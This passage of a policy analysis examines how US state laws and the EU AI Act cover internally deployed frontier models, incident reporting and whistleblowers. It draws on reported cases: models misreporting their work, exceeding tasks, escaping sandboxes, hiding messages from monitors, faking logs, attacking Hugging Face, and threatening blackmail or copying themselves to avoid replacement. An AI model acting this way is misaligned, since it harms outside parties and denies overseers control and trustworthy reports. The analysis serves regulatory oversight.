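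The two states also differ in what officials may do with a summary. New York's office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general where appropriate. California's Act expressly lets officials pass on incident reports and covered employees' reports, but has no such provision for internal-use summaries. The annual report from California's Office of Emergency Services covers only incidents, so it excludes the summaries. New York's annual report, which starts in January 2028, must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could publish how many developers had filed summaries, or how many had filed none.

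New York's territorial limit matters more for unreleased models than for released ones. A popular released model will almost automatically fall within it, but a model that a company trains in Texas for its staff in California might not. A single employee using that model from a New York office might be enough to bring it within the limit. SB 53 has no equivalent limit.

### Europe before release

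Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. A company could therefore argue that the Act does not cover a model used only by its own staff.

Other provisions weaken that argument. An AI system, roughly a model together with the software that makes it usable, can come under the Act when a company puts it into service, which includes using it internally. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act therefore probably covers internal deployment, and that a general-purpose model comes under it once the company integrates the model into a system. They consider the main exception narrow, because Article 2(6) exempts only systems developed and deployed solely for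 scientific research and development. A model that the company also uses for payroll would not qualify.

Recital 97 in the Act's preamble states that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. However, it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. According to the chapter *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it remains open whether and how far the Act applies to internal deployment.

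The hardest case, and the most important for AI safety, is a company using one model to design and train the next. The company can describe all of that work as research and development, even if hundreds of staff depend on the model every day. That description becomes less convincing the longer the use lasts and the more it supports products the company sells, but the Act gives no date or number for when it stops applying.

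The Code of Practice covers more of a model's life, for companies that sign it. Kwon and Casper note that signatories must report serious incidents throughout the model's lifecycle. Signatories must also reassess a model with systemic risk when its capabilities change materially, although they decide what counts as material. But the detailed report on a model is due only when the company places it on the market. Until then, the AI Office mainly has the company's general safety framework.

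Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The American state laws have no equivalent requirement. If the requirement applies to models that a company has no plans to release, European officials would at least know that those models exist.

### Two models that OpenAI held back

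OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On September 28 it announced that it had shelved the release because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance that persistence against staying within limits.

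The other case concerns the model behind the Erdős result, which OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that existing tests had missed and sometimes worked around the restrictions on its environment. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because steps that each looked acceptable could lead to an unacceptable result. The company then restored limited access. It disclosed the episode on July 20, 2026, several weeks after staff had begun using the model again.

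OpenAI's revenue makes it a large frontier developer, and both models very likely took more than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 was in force throughout. It required no transparency report for either model while OpenAI kept the model in-house, but the company's framework applied to both. The decision on Astra resembles the review before deployment that a framework must describe, though Jain referred to the company's own standard for safety and alignment. OpenAI described its use of the long-horizon model as limited, so the review required before "extensive" internal use may not have applied. The framework's section on internal use is not limited to extensive use, and it must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight.

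OpenAI also owed California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of either model. It is doubtful whether the most relevant tests qualified. A test of whether a model accurately reports its work is not obviously a test for the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, even though a model that conceals its actions would make such a catastrophe harder to prevent. OpenAI could reasonably have included those results or left them out. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which it did.

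New York's Act was not yet in force. Under its current guidance, a summary of an assessment made in May would have been due by July 30, ten days after OpenAI published its post. Under the abandoned first version of the law, OpenAI would have had to publish a safety protocol before its staff used either model for ordinary work. In Europe, the Code would not have required a detailed report until OpenAI placed a model on the market. If the AI Act covers internal use, OpenAI's general safety framework and the duty to report serious incidents applied to both models.

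Almost all public information about the two cases comes from OpenAI, through its own post and Jain's comments to the Wall Street Journal. Jain told the newspaper that Astra had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The newspaper's report did not identify the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, so readers cannot judge how serious the decline was. The post on the long-horizon model gave concrete examples of what went wrong, which an internal-use summary does not have to include. It did not give the date of the pause, the number of staff with access or the number of failures.

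If OpenAI had released Astra, it would have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, but it could have omitted the two evaluations if they were not part of those assessments. SB 53 also might not have stopped the company from giving a different reason for the delay, such as a shortage of computing power, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk, the management of that risk, and compliance with the framework.

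Digital Trends reported that OpenAI will investigate the cause of the problems and keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI can continue that work indefinitely without a transparency report.

### Why internal models may need more coverage

Narayan (2026) writes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that companies often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper note that researchers use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. A transparency report published at release can therefore arrive months after the riskiest use began and describe a more restricted version of the model.

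These models also help to build their successors. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI had generated about 90 percent of internal code, and another that the company's model Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI set a target of building an automated research intern by September 2026, which it says it met, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a flawed model writes the training code or safety tests for the next one, the flaw may pass into a product whose transparency report does not mention the earlier model. The quarterly reports on automated research under RAISE Act 2.0 would cover part of this risk.

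Models can also cause serious harm before release. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on an internal research model, according to Narayan. On September 20, another OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI said that this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

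Kwon and Casper compare this with industries where regulators start earlier. American drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear facilities. The comparison is a better argument for giving officials early access than for publishing early. It also assumes that the regulator has staff who can understand what they see. A disaster agency or a new office in a financial regulator would have to hire such staff first.

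### Objections and replies

Trade secrets are the most obvious objection, and they are a strong argument against immediately publishing what an unreleased model can do, because competitors would learn what to build and when to expect the launch. They are not a strong argument against telling the state, since a confidential filing already protects them, so they do not justify a summary with no fixed contents. Companies could also publish a year later, when an account of how many staff used a model and what it could access would usually have little commercial value. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

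Security is a more serious concern because it applies to confidential filings as well. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses, or of who can access its weights, would help a thief, and an office that held such accounts from every leading developer would be an attractive target. The state can reduce this risk by asking for less sensitive facts. For example, a company can report that 400 employees use a model with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off without explaining how to defeat the safeguards that remain. Narayan proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulation, which might mean that each state doesn't have to build its own secure system. Some risk would remain, which is a good reason to keep test transcripts and technical details at the company, where officials can inspect them.

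The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let regulators request code, data and model weights. But according to Kwon and Casper, its enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system outside the company. Regulators would also need to know already which companies to investigate.

Constant changes to internal models are harder to deal with. A released model usually has a version and a launch date. Kwon and Casper explain that a company may continuously retrain an internal model and connect it to other systems, so a report could be out of date before an official reads it. Neither state specifies which changes developers must report between filings. If developers had to report every modification, officials would receive far more reports than they could use, and researchers would spend their time on paperwork.

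Even so, OpenAI's account of the long-horizon model shows that companies make distinct decisions about internal models. OpenAI gave a limited group access, withdrew it, and restored it after new tests. A law could require a short report after decisions of this kind, such as when a company:

- gives a model to more than a set number of staff or agents
- lets it change production code or start training runs
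- pauses its use for safety reasons

These decisions happen much less often than changes to the model, and someone at the company usually has to approve them. A developer could still split one large expansion into several small ones to stay below a numerical trigger, so the state would also need the quarterly filing.

New York might be able to require reports on internal use, with fixed contents, without a new statute. Its Act authorizes the office to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, which seems to cover such reports. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power, and the annual review by the state's Department of Technology does not have to cover the definition of "deploy" or the contents of the internal-use summary.

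## Which incidents must be reported

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California even if the developer is small and has never released the model involved. But few events count as critical safety incidents. When agents run by OpenAI broke into another AI company's computers in July 2026, state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

### California's four categories

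The text of the Act, which AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Weights: someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a frontier model gets out of control and causes a death or bodily injury.
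- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The weights category leaves out most thefts. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California under this category until somebody was hurt. The injury might come a year later, when the thieves ran the model without safeguards, and the developer might be unable to connect it to the stolen copy.

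On the natural reading, the catastrophe category covers only harm on the scale used to define catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A looser reading would count any harm that results when a model does one of the things listed in the definition, such as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack. But evading the developer's control is also on that list, so the looser reading would cover any harm from an escaped model, and the loss-of-control category would have no reason to require a death or injury.

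Damage to intangible property counts toward the $1 billion, so the value of stolen data could be included. The bill excludes lost equity value, according to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so a fall in the victim's share price would not count.

A loss-of-control incident must be reported if it injures even one person. The Act does not define "loss of control", and people could disagree about whether an agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong files is out of control or has only made a mistake. The injury requirement makes this ambiguity matter less, since few such mistakes physically hurt anyone.

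Deception is the only category of reportable incident that doesn't require harm. However, the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the Act doesn't say what the increase should be measured against. A developer could compare the model with its predecessor or with what the developer's own safety assessment had predicted. A developer that already expected its model to be deceptive might conclude from the second comparison that an episode of deception had not increased the risk.

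The definitions also weaken the 24-hour rule for emergencies. That rule applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so the event must already fit one of the four categories. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network and is about to shut down its ventilators, but has not yet deceived or hurt anyone, the Act, read literally, requires no report until a patient is harmed. A court might interpret the wording broadly to avoid that result, but a developer in an emergency would have to decide from the text alone.

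### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's final Act and the Illinois Act use nearly the same categories as California, so an event that does not qualify in California is unlikely to qualify in either state. The main difference is when the reporting period begins. Suppose an engineer finds strong signs on a Monday that a model has falsified its logs, and the company confirms it three weeks later. The 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois would probably end that first Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, so the state might not receive a report until 36 days after the engineer found the signs.

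The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 had a much wider definition. It covered known cases of critical harm, and also four kinds of event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm:

- a frontier model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested
- theft, escape or unauthorized access involving the weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
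- unauthorized use of the model

Nobody had to be hurt in any of these cases. The amendment of March 2026 replaced this list with California's categories.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A large leak of personal data might qualify. In the Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies out its own weights. The Code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

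The European definition therefore counts more things as harm, but it still generally requires harm. Signatories must include data on near misses in an incident report only if the near misses appear to be connected to the serious incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Agents running on them escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials, among other means, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

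Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had publicly named OpenAI as the source. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on July 11–13, and the company discovered its own role on July 20. OpenAI announced its findings the next day.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on August 26. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In OpenAI's first account, by contrast, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site,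 still described the attack in September as an attempt to steal the answers.

The investigation was narrow, according to Mission Local. OpenAI gave the investigators access to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, said it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when. Under a reporting law, the deadline depends on what the company knew and when.

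At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, noted in September that OpenAI had notified the authorities in Europe. The notification does not prove that the attack was legally a serious incident, because a company can notify a regulator out of caution.

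A company can still be liable for an event it had no duty to report. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion would probably be a crime under federal computer-fraud law if a foreign state had carried it out. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. In November he sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

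### Testing the attack against the text

| Category in SB 53 | What fits | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access to another company's systems | A death or bodily injury from access to a frontier model's weights |
| Catastrophe | An unsupervised cyberattack, by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
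| Loss of control | Agents that left the test environment and attacked an outside company | A death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Hidden messages between agents and falsified activity logs | Whether the evaluation exemption applies, and whether the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk |

Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the first three categories. The deception category is harder because some of the agents' conduct closely matches it. According to Mission Local's summary of the findings, that conduct included sending secret messages and faking parts of their own logs. A model that falsifies the records its developer uses to monitor it has used a deceptive technique against that monitoring.

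The exemption covers deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. The models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment, attack another company or falsify their logs. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test inevitably rewards getting past controls, and that the test environment was itself a control. This reply might bring the escape within the exemption, but it is much less convincing for the falsified logs, which would not have been a normal part of a hacking exercise.

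If the exemption does not apply, the state's conclusion has to rest on catastrophic risk. One can reasonably argue that the attack did not demonstrate a material increase in that risk. The attack was not close to killing 50 people, the agents were trying to do well on a test, Hugging Face stopped them without outside help, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that the versions for customers would have.

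However, the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing and using a model, so it does not matter that customers would have received a safer version. Hundreds of agents coordinated an unsupervised cyberattack, and some of them hid this from the company in charge of them. If they had attacked a power company for the same trivial reason, their motive would have done little to limit the damage. METR's finding on motive may make the risk look greater, because it suggests that a model can attack an outsider without having a hostile aim.

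The attack may therefore have been reportable. The state's contrary view is defensible, but it depends on a disputed judgment about risk rather than a clear exclusion. Snow also stated that view 16 days before METR published its account of how the agents behaved.

### Which exclusion mattered

The attack did not have to appear in California's records, perhaps because one of the models was unreleased, nobody was physically hurt, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation.

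It makes no difference whether the model has been released. None of the four categories of incident mentions deployment, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use, which would be pointless if such incidents did not count. Models early in training may not be covered, however. The Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that escaped after 6 × 10^25 might not yet be one, even if the developer planned to train it much further. The developer would already be a frontier developer, but on a literal reading it would have no frontier model to report on.

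The attack fell outside the loss-of-control category only because it caused no physical injury. If one patient had been injured because the agents disrupted a hospital, OpenAI would have had to report the incident, even though it began in an evaluation.

The evaluation exemption applies to only one of the four incident categories, deception, and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. Press accounts describe a broader exemption than the text supports. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting requirements as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

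There are good reasons for such an exemption. Researchers deliberately provoke bad behavior to find it before customers do. The committee's analysis of SB 53 describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers told Claude that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude indicated that it would blackmail him. In another experiment, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer intended for the new version. If developers had to report every such result, the careful ones would file the most reports, and some might test less.

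A case involving Anthropic's Mythos model shows where the exemption might end. In April 2026, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the purpose of the exercise by working out a way to reach the wider internet. If it had also deceived Anthropic during this second escape, the company would have struggled to argue that it had designed the test to elicit that deception. Without deception, neither escape would be reportable unless it led to physical injury or a catastrophe.

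State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. The first version of New York's RAISE Act probably would have covered it too, had it been in force, because the agents acted autonomously in ways nobody had requested and OpenAI's controls failed. Increased risk would still have been in dispute, but that version had no exemption for evaluations.

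### Near misses and GovAI's proposals

In a GovAI policy brief published on September 18, 2026, Zaheed Kara argues that current rules do not reliably bring incidents to light. The public learned about the recent ones from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies, and AI developers that chose to disclose them.

The brief's first recommendation is to require reports of near misses. A near miss is an event that reveals a dangerous failure but causes too little harm to meet the legal definition of an incident. The argument for collecting these reports is that how much harm a failure causes can depend on luck. An agent that escapes could find a public chatbot and do little damage, or find the controls of a chemical plant and kill people. The developer would need to fix the same flaw in either case.

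The months before the July attack support this argument. OpenAI had detected irregular activity by May, and Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company's agents had been breaking out for months. If the law had required reports of near misses, California might have heard about the problem two months before Hugging Face did. An earlier report might not have prevented the attack, however, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test.

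GovAI also recommends covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would partly spell out what California's law already implies, but it would also settle the dispute over evaluations and could close the gap for half-trained models. Legislators would need to coordinate this change with the first recommendation, because if they added training incidents but kept the requirement of death or injury, the Hugging Face attack would still fall outside three of the four categories.

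The other five recommendations concern what happens before and after a report:

- Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI could not then have kept its own response outside the investigation, provided the law gave investigators full access.
- Developers would need more reliable ways to identify which agents were responsible for an action. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.
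- The law would specify which data developers must preserve, which matters more when agents can falsify their logs.
- Regulators would pilot safe harbors, meaning protection from some legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly.
- Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, regulators would check that they did, and other developers would learn the lessons.

Bonta's lawsuit shows why a safe harbor might be needed and would be controversial. A developer that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has a reason to interpret the definitions narrowly. But if a report protected OpenAI from liability for breaking into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could reasonably object that the state had given up the company's claim in exchange for information. A more limited safe harbor could stop regulators from using the report itself to impose penalties but still let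 the victim sue.

### OpenAI's request

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask California to amend SB 53, according to Constantin. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. The company's definition of these incidents, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

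The word "could" makes this definition broader than SB 53's in one respect, because no damage has to occur. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify, as would a blocked attempt that could have succeeded. In other respects the definition is narrow. An agent that wiped a company's servers without being able to read anything would have destroyed information but might not have compromised its confidentiality. An agent that hid its work from OpenAI and never approached an outside company would not qualify. The agent that reached a public chatbot during a training run in September probably would not qualify either.

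The request, as Engadget quotes it, is for a duty to monitor, not a duty to report. A developer could monitor its models and find such cases without telling the state. Legislators would have to add the conduct to the definition of a critical safety incident, or create a separate duty to report it, before officials could count on hearing about such cases.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

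On September 18, Governor Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to expand the definition of reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported that the order used the Hugging Face attack as its example of an incident the new definition should include.

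The simplest way to do this would be to delete the words about death and bodily injury from the loss-of-control category. The attack would then be reportable without any argument about deception. But because "loss of control" is undefined, the state might also receive a report whenever a coding agent edited a file it had been told to leave alone. Legislators could instead list specific events, such as an agent leaving its authorized environment, entering a third party's system without permission, or disabling the tools that monitor it. A developer can more easily check whether these events happened than assess whether catastrophic risk has increased.

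The recommendations published on November 18 call for expanded incident reporting and verified plans for shutting models down, and would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor's release refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. CalMatters reported that the recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

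The Legislature would have to pass a bill for these proposals to change SB 53's definition. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Until a new law takes effect, another attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same questions.

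### Moran's federal bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has proposed a federal bill with a seven-day deadline for reporting incidents. Under the bill, the federal government would not have to wait for developers to report incidents voluntarily.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law that developers can follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal law must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal law, even if that law requires no report to California. A seven-day reporting deadline is stricter than California's 15-day one, but the office would presumably also have to compare how the two laws define an incident. If it designated a federal law that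 had a good definition but no arrangement for sharing reports, California could lose its direct source of information about incidents.

### Could too many reports hide the serious ones?

After the Hugging Face attack, California's Office of Emergency Services defended a narrow definition of a reportable incident. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible as a general principle, because AI companies deal with phishing emails, stolen laptops and failed logins like everyone else, and the state doesn't need an AI incident report about each one. But in the Hugging Face attack, an AI company's own models carried out the attack.

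A better objection to near-miss reporting is that officials could miss serious reports among many minor ones. Models in training constantly attempt forbidden actions, and existing controls block most of these attempts. TheWrap noted that OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behavior in September, including cases of agents covering up mistakes and presenting invented data as fact. Covering up a mistake is deceptive, but it would rarely demonstrate an increased risk of 50 deaths. If the law required reports of all such episodes, officials would receive accounts of agents inventing data alongside accounts of models escaping.

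If eight developers each reported 20 minor events a week, they would submit 8,320 reports a year. At half an hour each, reading them would take 4,160 hours, or the work of about two full-time employees. The state can afford that, but the greater danger is that someone who reads 80 similar reports a week will stop noticing the unusual one, especially if the developer has written it to sound routine. SB 53 would make this worse unless legislators changed it, because the office must review every critical safety incident report a developer submits.

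Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information as another of California's early design choices. One solution would be two kinds of report. A developer would report within days if a model entered an outsider's systems, escaped its environment or deceived the people monitoring it. Less serious events could go into a quarterly table, with a count for each type and a sentence on anything new. Large developers already send the state quarterly summaries about internal use, so they could attach the table to those.

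The developer would still classify its own incidents, and it could put an embarrassing escape in the quarterly table of minor incidents. Fixed descriptions of the urgent incidents would limit its discretion, and an auditor could check a sample of the minor ones against the company's logs. This would not eliminate mistakes, but the state would at least have a record of a misclassified incident. Under the present law, a developer that wrongly decides an incident does not have to be reported may send the state nothing.

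The state's current problem is a lack of information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A narrow definition makes compliance harder to verify, because officials would expect to receive no reports even if every company complied and no incident qualified.

### What a shorter deadline would change

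The table compares the deadlines by applying them to the July attack. It assumes that the attack was reportable under every rule, that every rule was already in force, and that each deadline ran from July 20, when OpenAI discovered its role in the attack.

| Rule | Time allowed | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's November recommendations | 48 hours | July 22 |
| New York and Illinois Acts | 72 hours | July 23 |
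| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | July 25 |
| Moran's federal bill | 7 days | July 27 |
| SB 53 | 15 days | August 4 |

OpenAI announced its role on July 21, ahead of all five, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference in this case, though it could matter a great deal with a company that preferred to wait. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, which addresses the usual objection that a short deadline may pass before the developer understands what happened.

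A reporting deadline has no effect while the developer is unaware of the incident. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion by July 16, at least four days before OpenAI's reporting period could have started on these assumptions. As a member of the public, Hugging Face could have filed its own report with California, but the Office of Emergency Services would not have had to review it.

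## Which employees and contractors can report under protection

If a developer does not report an incident, state officials find out only if someone else tells them. When an incident has no outside victim, such as Hugging Face, the only people who know about it usually work for the developer, and they may lose a job or a contract if they speak. Which workers the law protects therefore affects how complete the official record can be.

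Protecting contractors would make the most difference to incidents that only contractors see, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose three contractors know about an unreported incident, and each decides independently whether to tell the state. Each has a 20 percent chance of doing so with legal protection and a 5 percent chance without it. The chance that at least one tells the state is 14 percent (1 − 0.95³) if none of them is protected and 49 percent (1 − 0.8³) if all of them are. If ten protected employees also know about the incident, protecting the three contractors raises the chance only from 91 to 94.5 percent.

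### California's covered employees

SB 53 placed its staff protections in a new chapter of California's Labor Code. The chapter defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A person must be an employee of a frontier developer and have this responsibility to be covered. The chapter does not specify whether this responsibility must be the person's main job or can be a small part of it.

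*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organization LawAI, describes readings of the definition that range from anyone with some responsibility for information security, which could include a large share of a company's staff, to only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects a court may have to decide.

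The Labor Code chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the rules for developers' reports do. Its definition includes a theft of model weights that causes only property loss. A developer would not have to report such a theft to the state, but the broader definition gives the engineer who guards the weights a stronger claim to be a covered employee. The definition also applies to general-purpose models of any size, so a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger from a model below the compute threshold, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

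Covered employees can report catastrophic dangers as well as violations of SB 53, but the law defines catastrophic danger narrowly. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths is too small, and that hundreds of deaths might not count if they occurred separately, because the definition requires a single incident. A cyberattack directed by a human does not count, whatever its scale.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a catastrophic danger before anything has gone wrong. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that the law protects staff only if a safety problem has already injured or killed someone, if they predict a catastrophe, or if they report a violation of law. Its comparison with other laws lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. However, the requirement of death or injury is part of the definition of an incident, which determines whose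 job qualifies. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency, told the outlet that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. SB 53 requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but an employee who is unsure whether a flaw could kill 20 people or 200 might still keep quiet.

Protection also depends on who receives the information. SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. It lists "a federal authority" among the permitted recipients, but Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that the term may not include members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, is not on the list. An employee who wants to warn about a danger that breaks no law has to go to the Attorney General instead.

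A covered employee can sue a developer that retaliates, but must show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Courts can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing it would discourage other employees from speaking. Luskin objects that the Act does not specify back pay or damages, although LawAI concludes that the Labor Code's existing remedies apply. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is a hundredth of the maximum for failing to report an incident and 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

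### The anonymous channel inside the company

SB 53's internal channel could improve the official record even if no employee contacts the state. A company that has received a detailed internal report of an incident would struggle to claim that it had not discovered the incident and that its 15-day reporting period had not begun. Large developers must also share these reports, and their responses to them, with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

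An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore report an honest suspicion with little evidence and have no claim under this part of SB 53 if the company worked out who sent the report and dismissed them.

A company may easily work out who made a report. If five people tested a model and one of them reports a problem with the tests, the company can narrow the source to those five. SB 53 does not forbid it from trying to identify the person. The Act also requires only a "reasonable" process, so a company could let its own lawyers run the reporting channel, although their duty is to the company. Smaller frontier developers don't need a channel. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, though New York now expects Anthropic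 to register as one too.

### The general whistleblower law

An employee who falls outside SB 53's definition can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of law. They may report to any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, or testify before a public body conducting an inquiry.

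This law became more useful to AI workers when SB 53 took effect and created new violations to report. A billing engineer who learns that a frontier developer concealed a critical safety incident is now protected when reporting it to the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General. The same applies if a large developer ignores its own safety framework or publishes a misleading statement about it. The engineer is probably not a covered employee, and if so, the report would not be counted in the Attorney General's annual total of staff reports.

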